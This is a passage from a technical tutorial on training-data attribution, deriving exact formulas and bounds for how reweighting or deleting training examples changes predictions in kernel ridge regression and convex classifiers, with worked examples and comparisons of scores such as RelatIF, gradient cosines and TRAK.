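When the leverage is at most 1/2, the factor h_i / (1 − h_i) is at most 1, so |r_i| |ρ_i(x)| bounds the effect of any reweighting, including deletion. House A from the first section has a leverage of 0.467, so this bound applies to it. Its residual is 28,000 dollars and its relative kernel at house C is 0.8, so reweighting A cannot change C's predicted price by more than 22,400 dollars. Deleting A changed that price by 19,600 dollars, and the earlier bound, which used only raw kernel values, was 28,000 dollars. Any example with an exact copy in the training data also has a leverage of at most 1/2.

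### When only the diagonal values are known

Software for Gaussian processes commonly reports a variance at each input, which gives c(x, x), without reporting covariances between inputs. If c(x, x_i) is unknown, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality still limits it:

|c(x, x_i)| ≤ √(c(x, x) h_i).

Substituting this into the exact formula bounds the effect of deletion by

|r_i| √(c(x, x) h_i) / (1 − h_i).

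With c(x, x) = 1.145, the bound for deleting x_1 is 0.375 × 0.846/0.375 = 0.846. The true effect is 0.525, or 62 per cent of the bound. This matches cos_1(x) = 0.62 because the cosine is by definition the fraction of the Cauchy-Schwarz limit that c(x, x_i) reaches. The same inequality implies Cook's 1977 guarantee that the scaled change in a prediction is never larger than at the deleted point, where the cosine is 1.

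The cruder bound from the first section, |r_i| √(k(x, x) k(x_i, x_i)) / λ, gives 0.375/0.5 = 0.75 here, which is tighter than 0.846. A second inequality, which also needs only diagonal values, improves on both. The training data together lower the variance at x from k(x, x) to λc(x, x), in this case from 1 to 0.5725. Deleting x_i raises the variance again by λc(x, x_i)² / (1 − h_i), and that rise cannot exceed the total reduction of 0.4275. Rearranging gives

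|c(x, x_i)| ≤ √((1 − h_i)(k(x, x)/λ − c(x, x))).

For x_1, the right-hand side and the resulting deletion bound are both 0.566. This second inequality is tighter than Cauchy-Schwarz when the data constrain the function at x only weakly, and looser when they constrain it strongly. The smaller of the two deletion bounds never exceeds the cruder one.

Cauchy-Schwarz also keeps the cosine between −1 and 1. The relative kernel has no such limit, because

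ρ_i(x) = cos_i(x) × √(c(x, x) / c(x_i, x_i)),

and the square root can be large when the data leave the function freer at x than at x_i. In the floor-area model, reweighting the small house moves the mansion's prediction four times as far as its own. The relative kernel is 4 and the cosine is 1. Amplification can occur even when every input has k(x, x) = 1, where the raw ratio cannot exceed 1. If we replace the test point in the two-point example with one whose similarities to x_1 and x_2 are 0.9 and 0.1, its relative kernel is 1.04 and its cosine is 0.89. The point x_2 restrains the function at x_1 more than at the test point, so the test point moves further. An analyst who assumes that an example always affects its own prediction most could underestimate the effect elsewhere.

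### Normalising to rank: RelatIF

Much of the literature normalises for a different purpose, which is to choose training examples that explain a prediction to a user. Influence functions are often poorly suited to this because they return the same few mislabelled or unusual examples for many different inputs. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, attribute this to the lack of any limit on how much reweighting an example disturbs the rest of the model. They instead look for the example that can change the loss on a test point most for a fixed amount of disturbance.

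Let g_i be the gradient of example i's loss, g_test that of the test loss, and H the Hessian of the training loss. The influence of example i on the test loss is then I_test,i = g_testᵀH⁻¹g_i, with the sign chosen so that helpful examples score positively. Barshan and colleagues consider two limits on the disturbance:

- For θ-RelatIF, the parameters may move by at most a distance b. The chosen example maximises |I_test,i| / ‖H⁻¹g_i‖.
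- For ℓ-RelatIF, the expected squared change in loss, averaged over labels drawn from the model's own predicted distribution, may be at most b². The chosen example maximises |I_test,i| / √I_i,i, where I_i,i is the example's influence on its own loss.

Both proofs assume that the first-order approximation is exact. Changing the weight of example i by ε then changes the test loss by |ε I_test,i| and moves the parameters by |ε| ‖H⁻¹g_i‖. The parameters can move by at most b, so |ε| can be at most b / ‖H⁻¹g_i‖. Inserting that value gives the first formula, since b is the same for every example. The second formula follows in the same way.

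In kernel ridge regression, g_i is proportional to r_i z_i, where z_i is the feature vector of x_i. If H includes the penalty, I_test,i is proportional to r_i c(x, x_i) and √I_i,i is proportional to |r_i| √h_i. Dividing the first by the second cancels the magnitude of the residual, so for a given test point ℓ-RelatIF ranks the training points by the absolute value of the cosine-normalised kernel. A huge residual therefore does not raise an outlier's rank, whereas under the ordinary influence function it multiplies the outlier's score.

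The ranking is not the same as one based on the relative kernel, which divides by h_i where ℓ-RelatIF divides by √h_i. To see what √h_i measures, recall that M = Σ z_j z_jᵀ + λI and h_i = z_iᵀM⁻¹z_i. Inserting MM⁻¹ gives

h_i = Σ_j c(x_j, x_i)² + λ‖M⁻¹z_i‖².

The sum covers the squared movements at all the training inputs, and the last term penalises the change in the fitted function. For x_1, the total of 0.625 consists of 0.391 from x_1, 0.016 from x_2 and 0.219 from the penalty. The relative kernel therefore compares the movement at x with the movement at x_i, while the ℓ-RelatIF score compares the movement at x with the disturbance to the whole model.

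Barshan and colleagues tested both versions on a logistic regression trained on handwritten digits. They found the most helpful training example for each of 10,000 test images. Influence functions returned only 2,704 different examples, and the model gave their labels a mean probability of 0.168, so most were examples it misclassified. The figures for ℓ-RelatIF were 8,776 and 0.938. A small convolutional network trained on photographs showed the same pattern. The third test used a network that classifies surnames by language. To explain why the network classified "Vasyukov" as Russian, influence functions returned six Russian names that it had misclassified as Japanese, while RelatIF returned names such as "Gasyukov" and "Haryukov".

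To measure the effect of the normalisation, Barshan and colleagues removed the top-ranked training example for each of 100 test digits and refitted the logistic regression. Removing the example ranked first by the influence function changed the test loss by 0.0106 on average (standard error 0.0023), against 0.0086 (standard error 0.0028) for ℓ-RelatIF. The disturbance to the losses on the training set was 0.879 for the influence function and 0.068 for ℓ-RelatIF. RelatIF therefore found examples with a comparable effect on the test point and about a thirteenth of the effect on the training losses. Such examples are suitable for explaining a prediction, but someone looking for bad data may want the disruptive ones, and Barshan and colleagues suggest that such a user would wish to see both lists.

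### Gradient cosine scores

A simpler score leaves out the Hessian and takes the cosine of the angle between the two loss gradients. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared it with 13 other scores on image, text and tabular data, using logistic regression and neural networks. Their first test checked whether a score's ranking changes when an untrained model replaces the trained one, and all the gradient-based scores passed. The second checked whether the top-ranked training example belongs to the class that the model predicts for the test example. For the third, they merged several original classes into one before training, then checked whether the top-ranked training example came from the same original class as the test example.

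| Score | Same class | Same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| ℓ-RelatIF | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The numbers are average success rates. Hanawa and colleagues attribute the failures to the lengths of the vectors. A dot product is the cosine multiplied by both lengths, so a training example with an extremely long gradient can have the largest dot product even if its cosine with the test gradient is barely positive. Such examples were rare in their experiments, but the influence function and the dot product repeatedly selected them, whatever the class of the test example.

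The near-perfect score on the first test partly reflects label information built into the gradient cosine. For linear logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that the gradient cosine equals the cosine between the two inputs times the cosine between the two residual vectors (predicted probabilities minus the true label). The residual cosine is never negative for examples of the same class but can be for examples of different classes. The test on merged classes is more informative, because the residual cosine alone does no better than chance there.

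For a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, Hanawa and colleagues found that RelatIF's top example shared the predicted class only 12 per cent of the time, close to the 10 per cent expected by chance. This conflicts with the results of Barshan and colleagues, who had shown visually similar images of the right class for a similar network on the same data. The networks were not identical, and differences in how the two teams handled the Hessian may also matter. Taking a cosine does not correct a score whose inverse Hessian is unreliable.

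None of these tests involved reweighting, so they measure whether an explanation looks sensible rather than whether the chosen example affects the prediction. For squared error with a single output, the gradient of example i's loss is −2r_i z_i, and the gradient cosine is k(x, x_i) / √(k(x, x) k(x_i, x_i)), up to a sign that depends on the two residuals. This cosine uses the raw kernel, so it ignores the other training points. In the two-point example, its absolute value is 0.8 for x_1 and 0.3 for x_2, whereas the cosines based on c are 0.62 and 0.03.

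Gradient cosines are now common in work on tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. *Select or Project?* (2026) uses them for language models because a large gradient could otherwise mask the alignment between two examples, and *ARIA* (2026) includes them among its methods for music models. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) adds a useful control for reinforcement learning by also ranking examples by gradient length alone, without reference to any target behaviour. If that ranking does nearly as well, the other scores succeed because of gradient length rather than direction. The paper also notes that compressing gradients to 128 dimensions would add noise of about 0.09 to each cosine, which is comparable to the signal.

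Evidence from retraining partly supports normalisation. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, score the training images of an image generator by similarity between normalised gradients. On CIFAR-10, they test a ranking by deleting the top 2 per cent of training images for each generated image, retraining, and generating the images again from the same random noise. They then measure how well the resulting changes can be distinguished from those after random deletions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.835. Restoring the gradient lengths lowered this to 0.783. The exact formula for a deletion also includes the factor r_i / (1 − h_i), which they leave out, but restoring it made almost no difference (0.838).

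Training points can still score highly for almost every output after gradient length is normalised away. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, examined four music generators with such training clips and measured how much of the variation in scores comes from each clip's average over all outputs. In the largest InspireMusic model, that share was 0.403 for gradient dot products and 0.401 for gradient cosines, so removing length made almost no difference. The outputs' gradients all point partly in a common direction, and any clip whose gradient does too has a high cosine with all of them.

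TRAK, which weights the dot product by an inverse matrix built from all the training gradients, cut the share to 0.036. Like the step from k to c, this weighting discounts directions that many training examples share. Han and colleagues also deleted 3,000 of the 30,000 training clips at a time and retrained. They deleted the clips with the highest scores for all outputs, for a cluster of outputs or for one prompt. In each case, and for all four models, deleting the clips chosen by TRAK lowered the likelihood of the targeted outputs more than deleting those chosen by the dot product. For these models, correcting for the rest of the training data mattered more than correcting for length.

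### Putting the scale back

A high normalised score is compatible with an effect of any size. Multiplying every label by ten multiplies every effect in kernel ridge regression by ten and leaves both normalised kernels unchanged. A training point at exactly x has a relative kernel and a cosine of 1, yet if its residual is zero, no change in its weight moves the prediction. The two-point example behaves as follows when only the penalty changes:

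| λ | Relative kernel at x | Cosine at x | Effect of deleting x_1 (size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.130 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.525 |
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.809 |

From the first row to the last, the effect of deleting x_1 grows sixfold, but the relative kernel barely changes and the cosine falls by more than half. A reader who used the cosine to measure the effect would therefore misidentify the model most sensitive to this deletion.

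*Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) proves that any attribution score satisfying five axioms must be a product α_i K(x_i, x), where K is a kernel and α_i is a weight for training point i that does not depend on the test point. One axiom is that an example with no effect on itself has no effect anywhere. Deletion in kernel ridge regression fits this form, with c as the kernel and α_i = −r_i / (1 − h_i), the negative of the leave-one-out residual. Ranking by the cosine amounts to giving every training point the same α_i.

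For the scores based on c, the missing factor is known exactly. To recover the size of the change at x:

- multiply |ρ_i(x)| by |δ r_i| h_i / (1 + δh_i);
- multiply |cos_i(x)| by |δ r_i| √(c(x, x) h_i) / (1 + δh_i).

When δ = −1, an upper bound can replace the true value of the residual, the leverage or c(x, x), because both products increase with each of these quantities if the normalised score is fixed.

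No such factor exists for the gradient cosine. The test input with similarity 0 to x_1 also has a gradient cosine of 0 with x_1, so any multiple of that cosine is 0, but deleting x_1 changes the prediction there by 0.15.

Even a score that keeps its scale can mispredict the effects of real interventions when it is computed from approximate quantities. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked fine-tuning examples for four language models by their approximate, unnormalised influence on the tendency to decline unanswerable questions. They then deleted the 2.5 per cent of examples at either end of the ranking, or doubled their weight, and retrained. The effects were unstable and sometimes opposite to those predicted.

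## Bounding the effect when the loss has no exact formula

The exact formulas for reweighting depend on squared error, which makes the equations for the best fit linear. Most classifiers use other losses, so we can only get the refitted model by running an iterative solver again. If the loss is convex, we can still bound the effect, because the penalty λ‖f‖² limits how far the model can move, and we can compute that limit from the old model alone.

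### Slopes in place of residuals

Write ℓ_i for the loss on example i, so that the model minimises Σ w_i ℓ_i(f(x_i)) + λ‖f‖². In classification the labels are 1 and −1, and the predicted class is the sign of f(x). Let g_i be the slope of ℓ_i, its derivative at the original prediction f(x_i):

| Loss | Formula | Slope g_i |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (y_i − f(x_i))² | −2(y_i − f(x_i)) |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−y_i f(x_i))) | −y_i / (1 + exp(y_i f(x_i))) |
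| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i))² | −2y_i max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i)) |

Logistic regression uses the second loss, and a smooth version of the support vector machine uses the third. A support vector machine is a classifier that ignores every example it already gets right by a sufficient margin.

The gradient of the objective is zero at the minimum, so the fitted function is still a weighted sum of similarities, f(x) = Σ α_i k(x, x_i), with coefficients α_i = −g_i/(2λ). For squared error, α_i = r_i/λ, as before.

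### A ball that contains the refitted model

Suppose we delete example i. As before, z_j is the feature vector of x_j and f(x_j) = z_jᵀβ. Primes mark the refitted model. Each model satisfies its own equation:

2λβ + Σ_j g_j z_j = 0,

2λβ' + Σ_{j≠i} g'_j z_j = 0.

Subtracting the first from the second and taking the inner product with β' − β gives

2λ‖β' − β‖² + Σ_{j≠i} (g'_j − g_j)(f'(x_j) − f(x_j)) = g_i z_iᵀ(β' − β).

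The slope of a convex loss never falls as the prediction rises. The two brackets in each product therefore never have opposite signs, and the sum is at least zero. If we drop the sum and substitute −2λα_i for g_i, we get

‖β' − β‖² ≤ −α_i z_iᵀ(β' − β),

and completing the square turns this into

‖β' − (β − ½α_i z_i)‖ ≤ ½|α_i| √k(x_i, x_i).

The refitted model lies in a ball that we can compute from the old model, β. One diameter of the ball runs from β to β − α_i z_i, which is the old model with example i's term removed and nothing else changed. The distance between the old and new models is therefore at most the length of that diameter, |α_i| √k(x_i, x_i). The argument relies on the penalty making the objective strongly convex, so that the objective rises by at least λ times the squared distance from its minimum.

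Adding an example works the same way. We evaluate its slope g_i at the old model's prediction, even though the old model was not trained on the example. The diameter runs from β to β − (g_i/2λ) z_i.

For a general change in the weight of example i, its term in the sum is multiplied by 1 + δ. The sum is still at least zero if the new weight is not negative, and the ball's diameter then runs from β to β + δα_i z_i. If we know the weight is reduced but not by how much, the ball for the largest possible reduction contains the balls for all smaller ones, because their diameters all start at β and point in the same direction.

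The proof requires nonnegative weights, because a negative weight turns a convex loss into a concave one. If an example has zero squared hinge loss, then α_i = 0 and its ball has radius zero, so deleting the example doesn't change the model.

### From the ball to a prediction

A prediction is the inner product of the coefficient vector with z, the feature vector of x. Over a ball, an inner product is largest and smallest at the two points reached from the centre by moving along z and against it. The new prediction at x therefore lies between the limits

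f(x) + ½δα_i k(x, x_i) ± ½|δα_i| √(k(x, x) k(x_i, x_i)).

These limits use only kernel values.

We can check the bounds on the two-point example with squared error, where we know the exact answer. The coefficient of x_1 is 0.75, so deleting x_1 moves the model by at most 0.75. The model actually moves by 0.661. The original prediction at x is 0.525, and the prediction after deletion must lie within 0.525 − 0.3 ± 0.375, or between −0.15 and 0.60. Its true value is 0. If the sign of f(x) were a predicted class, these limits would not determine the class after deletion, because they include both positive and negative values.

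For logistic regression on the same two inputs, with labels 1 and −1 and λ still 0.5, a numerical solver gives coefficients of 0.445 and −0.445 and a prediction of 0.222 at x. After x_1 is removed, the refitted model predicts −0.120, so the predicted class changes. The limits on this prediction are −0.178 and 0.267, which again don't determine the class. The distance bound of 0.445 is very close to the true distance of 0.425 this time. The proof ignores how much the remaining examples limit the change, and they limit it little here because the logistic loss has low curvature.

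The prediction at the reweighted example itself changes by an amount between 0 and δα_i k(x_i, x_i), so we know the direction of the change without refitting.

### The loss on the reweighted example

Up-weighting an example can never raise the model's loss on it. To see why, let J be the old objective, f the old model and f' the new one. Each model is the best under its own objective, so

J(f) ≤ J(f') and J(f') + δℓ_i(f'(x_i)) ≤ J(f) + δℓ_i(f(x_i)).

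Adding the two inequalities and cancelling J gives δℓ_i(f'(x_i)) ≤ δℓ_i(f(x_i)). The loss on example i therefore cannot rise if δ is positive, and cannot fall if δ is negative. This holds whenever both models are true minimisers, even without convexity.

Strong convexity also implies that the loss on example i changes by at least 2λ‖β' − β‖²/|δ|. The deletion case follows from a lemma in *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002). For example, deleting x_1 under squared error raises its loss from 0.14 to 1, and this rise of 0.86 exceeds the guaranteed minimum of 0.44.

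This inequality repairs a weakness of the ball. The ball's diameter grows in proportion to δ, whereas the true effect of up-weighting levels off. But a loss that cannot go below zero can fall by at most its original value, so for positive δ

‖β' − β‖ ≤ √(δ ℓ_i(f(x_i)) / (2λ)).

Raising the weight of x_1 to 10 moves the squared-error model by 0.34. The ball allows a distance of up to 6.75, and the second bound allows up to 1.13.

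### Several changes at once

The result for a single example is a special case of a theorem of Sivan, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *Incremental Sensitivity Analysis for Kernelized Models*. They compare a model trained on one data set with a model trained on another, where the second may lack some of the first set's examples, include new ones and use a different penalty. In the notation used here, with λ' for the new penalty, define

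q = ½(1 − λ/λ')β + (1/(4λ')) Σ γ_i z_i.

The sum covers the examples that appear in only one of the two data sets, where γ_i is g_i for an added example and −g_i for a removed one. The new model lies in the ball with centre β − q and radius ‖q‖, so it is at most 2‖q‖ from the old model. Its prediction at x is within ‖q‖√k(x, x) of f(x) − zᵀq.

Okumura, Suzuki and Takeuchi (2015), in *Quick sensitivity analysis for incremental data modification*, had already derived upper and lower limits of this kind for linear classifiers. They noted that the method would extend to kernels if the inner products involved could be written in terms of kernel values. Sivan and colleagues made this extension using the ball from their earlier proof for linear models. They showed that q is a weighted sum of training feature vectors, so ‖q‖ and zᵀq can be computed from sums of kernel values.

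The first term of q is zero when the penalty stays the same. The theorem still applies when the penalty changes, as it does with averaged losses. In the two-point example, deleting x_2 under an averaged loss halves λ, and the limits on f(x) become 0.41 and 1.31, with an exact value of 0.640. If λ stays at 0.5, the limits are 0.44 and 0.69, with an exact value of 0.533. Most of the extra width in the first case comes from the change of penalty.

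Updating the bound is cheap if the penalty is fixed. Let c_i = γ_i/(4λ). When one more example joins the list of changes, ‖q‖² grows by

c_i² k(x_i, x_i) + 2c_i Σ_j c_j k(x_i, x_j),

where j runs over the examples already on the list. The cost is one prediction from the old model, to get the slope, plus one kernel value for each earlier change. This is linear in the number of examples. Sivan and colleagues put the cost of algorithms that update the model itself at roughly the square of the number of examples with nonzero coefficients. An analyst can also reverse a change by subtracting the same amount, which suits a data set that gains and loses examples all the time.

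### How tight the ball is in practice

Sivan and colleagues tested the distance bound on squared-hinge classifiers with a Gaussian kernel. They trained on a full data set, removed 1, 10 or 50 examples, retrained, and divided the bound by the true distance between the two models. They report three data sets in detail, with 208, 1,000 and 1,000 examples. The bound was less than 1.2 times the true distance in more than 95 per cent of trials, and this held across penalties that differed by a factor of 100,000. The bound was tighter when the penalty was stronger.

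That is surprisingly good for an argument that ignores the remaining data, and the choice of kernel may explain it. For squared error, deleting example i moves the model by exactly

−α_i (z_i − Σ s_j z_j),

where Σ s_j z_j is the ridge regression prediction of z_i from the other feature vectors. The bound replaces the bracket with z_i. It is therefore nearly exact when an example resembles no other and poor when the others can reproduce it. In the two-point example the ratio is 1.13. If the two inputs were identical, it would be 1 + 1/λ, which is 3 at λ = 0.5 and 21 at λ = 0.05.

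The tests used the kernel exp(−‖x − x'‖²) on data with 24 to 60 features. With that many features, most pairs of examples probably have a similarity close to zero, which favours tight bounds. A wider kernel, or data with many near-copies, could give much looser bounds.

### Deciding which models to refit

Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates a classifier's error by predicting each example from a model trained on all the others. Doing this directly for n examples takes n refits. But if the lower and upper bounds on a left-out example's prediction have the same sign, its predicted class is certain and that refit is unnecessary.

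An older bound also serves this purpose. Zhang (2003), in *Leave-One-Out Bounds for Kernel Methods*, built it on the stability of the fitted parameters, and Sivan and colleagues state it as

|f'(x_i) − f(x_i)| ≤ |α_i| k(x_i, x_i).

For x_1 in the squared-error example, Zhang's bound on the change is 0.75, and the true change is 0.625. The ball gives the same maximum change of 0.75 but rules out an increase in the prediction. Zhang's limits on the new prediction at x_1 are −0.125 and 1.375, and the ball's are −0.125 and 0.625.

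Sivan and colleagues compared the two on seven data sets, averaging over five widths of the Gaussian kernel. The table gives the percentage of leave-one-out models that still needed refitting:

| Data set | Examples | Zhang | Sivan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 208 | 55.2 | 47.2 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 55.5 | 48.9 |
| Splice | 1,000 | 60.1 | 55.4 |
| German numer | 1,000 | 57.0 | 46.3 |
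| w5a | 9,888 | 23.3 | 22.5 |
| EEG eye state | 14,980 | 47.0 | 40.5 |
| a7a | 16,100 | 40.7 | 31.5 |

Deleting a training example can only push its prediction away from its label. If the old model misclassifies the example, the refitted model will too, and the one-sided limits are enough to show this. If the old model classifies it correctly, only the limit on the side away from its label matters. The two bounds agree on that side, so they determine the refitted model's classification in exactly the same cases. The gain over Zhang's bound therefore comes entirely from training examples that the old model misclassifies.

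The remaining cases are correctly classified examples whose margin is too small for the bounds to be conclusive. With the squared hinge, λ = 0.5 and k(x_i, x_i) = 1, the margin y_i f(x_i) must be above 2/3.

Avoiding even a modest share of refits can save a lot of time. On w5a, one fit took 436 seconds, and the bounds made 7,663 refits unnecessary in an average run. That comes to about 39 days of computing per run, or 193 days for the five runs.

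Two further experiments use the ball as a heuristic, without a guarantee. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label next, usually those whose predictions are closest to zero. Sivan and colleagues chose examples in batches of 10 but refitted only after every 100, using the midpoint of the two limits to estimate predictions between refits. On two data sets, this matched the accuracy of refitting after every 10 labels, with a tenth of the refits. However, the midpoint may not be close to the true prediction. In the squared-error example, the midpoint is 0.225 and the true prediction is 0.

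The other experiment used a data stream in which the pattern to be learned shifts over time. The algorithm kept a window of recent examples and refitted the model only when the average of ‖q‖ since the last refit passed a threshold. It was as accurate as refitting on a fixed schedule, with fewer refits, on both vehicle sensor data and an artificial rotating checkerboard.

### Bounds that cover every data set

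The ball depends on α_i, so we can compute it only after fitting a model. Bousquet and Elisseeff wanted a guarantee that holds before anyone sees the data. They define uniform stability as an upper bound on how much the loss at any point can change when we remove any one example from any training set of a given size.

For kernel models, they assume that k(x, x) is at most κ² and that the slope of the loss is at most σ in absolute value. Their objective averages the loss, dividing by n even after a point is deleted, so the λ used here is n times their penalty. The distance between the old and new models is then at most κσ/(2λ), any prediction changes by at most κ²σ/(2λ), and any loss changes by at most κ²σ²/(2λ). The first bound is the ball's diameter with the actual slope and similarity replaced by their upper limits.

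For the logistic loss, σ is 1. In the two-point example, the uniform bound on a change in prediction is therefore 1, compared with 0.445 for the distance bound from the ball. The ordinary hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i)), also has σ = 1. The theorem of Sivan and colleagues does not apply to it because it has a corner, but uniform stability covers it.

Squared error is harder to handle because its slope has no upper limit. Bousquet and Elisseeff assume labels between 0 and B and take σ = 2B, which is correct only if the predictions also stay in that range. Kernel predictions can leave it, as the prediction of −0.15 in the previous section did. *Structured Prediction by Conditional Risk Minimization* (Goh and Jaillet, 2016) instead bounds the predictions using the penalty, which gives a larger slope limit of 2B(1 + κ√(n/λ)). Its proof is slightly inconsistent because it defines the refit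 as an average over n − 1 examples but relies on Bousquet and Elisseeff's result, which keeps dividing by n.

For squared error, deleting x_1 from the two-point example gives these distances:

| λ | True distance | Ball | Uniform bound, σ = 2B | Uniform bound, larger σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.161 | 0.168 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.661 | 0.75 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 20 | 146 |

Every bound contains a factor of 1/λ. In the ball, this factor multiplies the actual slope, which shrinks as the model fits x_1 more closely, partly offsetting the growth of 1/λ as λ falls. The uniform bounds use the slope's worst value instead, so they grow without limit as λ falls, but they hold for every pair of labels in the range and every pair of inputs, including identical ones.

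A uniform bound is too loose to describe the effect of a particular example, but Bousquet and Elisseeff use it to limit the gap between a model's training error and its error on new data. For a support vector machine with the ordinary hinge loss, κ = 1, 10,000 examples and λ = 1,000, the error rate on new data exceeds a clipped version of the average training loss by at most 0.26, with 95 per cent confidence. If λ is 100, the limit is 2.5, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The penalty must therefore grow with the data set for the guarantee to be useful.

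For kernel ridge regression, *L2 Regularization for Learning Kernels* (2012) improves the uniform bound by replacing λ in the denominator with λ + λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ z_j z_jᵀ. λ_min measures how strongly the data constrain the model in its least constrained direction. When there are more features than examples, as is always the case with a Gaussian kernel, the data leave some direction unconstrained, so λ_min is zero and the improvement disappears.

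### Counting the curvature of the data

To get tighter bounds, we have to keep some of the term that the proof of the ball dropped, which describes how much the remaining examples limit the change in the model. A Newton step does this by treating the new objective as a quadratic, with the curvature at the old model, and moving to that quadratic's minimum. The step is exact for squared error, but for other losses the curvature changes along the way, so we need to bound the resulting error.

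Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, prove such a bound. It needs two numbers:

- e limits the error from treating the curvature as constant. At every point along the step, the change in the Hessian multiplied by the step has length at most e.
- b is a lower limit on the curvature in every direction, within some radius of the point where the step ends.

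If e/b is less than that radius and the objective is convex, the refitted model lies within e/b of the Newton estimate.

The proof resembles the one for the ball. If the curvature were constant, the gradient at the end of the step would be zero. Because the curvature changes, a gradient of length at most e can remain. The slope in any direction from that point rises by at least b per unit of distance, so the objective is increasing beyond a distance of e/b, and the minimum must lie within that distance.

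In the logistic example, the Newton estimate of f(x) after deleting x_1 is −0.1202. The penalty alone guarantees a curvature of at least 2λ = 1, so b = 1. The second derivative of the logistic loss is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of either class. For the remaining example, this derivative changes from 0.247 to 0.240 along the step, which gives e = 0.0012. The new prediction is therefore between −0.1214 and −0.1190, and the exact value is −0.1203. The whole interval is negative, so the predicted class changes, which could not be determined from the ball.

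Computing e by following the curvature along the whole step can be laborious in a larger problem. A shortcut is to use self-concordance, a property of losses whose curvature changes only in proportion to its own size and so cannot shrink or grow sharply over a short distance. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (Fisher, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows that the logistic loss has a version of this property when the inputs are bounded. If a prediction moves by t, its p(1 − p) changes by a factor of at most exp(t). In the example, the prediction at x_2 moves by 0.178 along the step, so the factor is at most 1.2 and e is at most 0.009, which is still small enough to determine the class.

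Fisher and colleagues use the property to bound a different error, the distance between the influence function computed from a sample and the one we would get with unlimited data. Under their assumptions and for large enough samples, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. It also grows with the square of an effective dimension that can be much smaller than the number of parameters. Their result supports treating an estimated influence as a stable property of the population, but it doesn't bound the difference between that estimate and the effect of an actual refit.

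Rubinstein and Hopkins bound that difference and show how much weaker a guarantee is when it relies on the penalty. Earlier bounds on the error of a Newton step scale with 1/λ³ if the penalty is the only guaranteed source of curvature. With n examples, d features and the penalty that usually predicts best, the earlier bound for deleting one example is of order n/d², so it gets looser as n grows.

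For logistic regression with n examples and d normally distributed features, Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the typical error is of order d/n², up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 examples and 10 features, this is one ten-millionth, ignoring constants. Their proof requires d to be much smaller than √n, which is 100 in this example, and they call the setting a deliberately simple toy model. The general theorem has no such restriction, but applying it to real data requires establishing e and b for that data.

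In the same setting, the influence function's typical error for one deletion is of order d^(3/2)/n², about √d times the Newton step's error. This matches the estimate from leverage, which multiplies a typical movement of about √d/n by an average leverage of about d/n.

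## Reweighting many points at once

Doubts about training data often concern a whole group of points, such as every sale that one estate agent reported or every image that one annotator labelled. Adding up the single-point effects can give a badly wrong estimate of the group's effect, even when each single-point effect is exact.

Suppose the training set is two identical examples with label 1 and k(x_1, x_2) = 1, and λ is 0.5. The model predicts 0.8 at their shared input. Deleting either example alone changes the prediction by only −0.133, because its copy remains. Deleting both lowers the prediction to 0, a change of −0.8. The effects of the two single deletions add up to −0.267, a third of the true change, and influence functions give an estimate of −0.16 for deleting both.

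### The exact group formula

Let T be the group of examples whose weights change. Write r_T for the list of their residuals, D for the diagonal matrix of their weight changes δ_i, C_TT for the table of regularised kernel values between members of the group, and c(x, T) for the row of values c(x, x_i). The prediction at x then changes by exactly

c(x, T) (I + D C_TT)⁻¹ D r_T.

The derivation starts as it did for a single point. Subtracting the equation for the old coefficients β from the equation for the new ones, β', gives

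M(β' − β) = Σ δ_i r'_i z_i,

where the sum runs over the group and r'_i is the residual of example i after the refit. Multiplying by M⁻¹ and taking the inner product with z shows that f(x) changes by c(x, T) D r'_T. We don't yet know the new residuals r'_T, but the same expression must hold at the group's own inputs, so

r_T − r'_T = C_TT D r'_T.

Solving for r'_T gives (I + C_TT D)⁻¹ r_T, and substituting this back gives the formula. The exact effect is therefore a sum of influence functions that use the residuals after reweighting. Each of those residuals depends on how the rest of the group is reweighted.

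In the duplicate example, both residuals are 0.2 and every entry of C_TT is 0.4. Deleting both points raises their residuals to 1, so the prediction changes by −(0.4 + 0.4) × 1 = −0.8.

For deletion there is a convenient shortcut. Since C_TT = I − λ[(K + λI)⁻¹]_TT, the new residuals are

r'_T = ([(K + λI)⁻¹]_TT)⁻¹ α_T.

Once we have the inverse from the original fit, deleting m examples only requires solving a system of m equations. Ten-fold cross-validation at a fixed λ therefore needs one fit and ten smaller solves.

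The approximations differ in how much of C_TT they use. For deletion, *Most Influential Subset Selection* expands the inverse as I + C_TT + C_TT² + ... and shows that summing the influence functions keeps only the first term. Summing the exact single effects keeps the diagonal of C_TT, which holds the leverages, but drops the off-diagonal entries, which link different examples.

| Estimate for deleting both copies | What it uses | Change |
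|---|---|---|
| Summed influence functions | I | −0.160 |
| Summed single deletions | Diagonal of C_TT | −0.267 |
| Second-order estimate | I + C_TT | −0.288 |
| Exact | All of C_TT | −0.800 |

Here each term in the expansion is 0.8 times the one before, so even the second-order estimate misses most of the effect. The same paper shows that deleting all m identical copies of a point, each with leverage h, has m(1 − h)/(1 − mh) times the effect of deleting one. This ratio is 6 in the example and grows without limit as h approaches 1/m.

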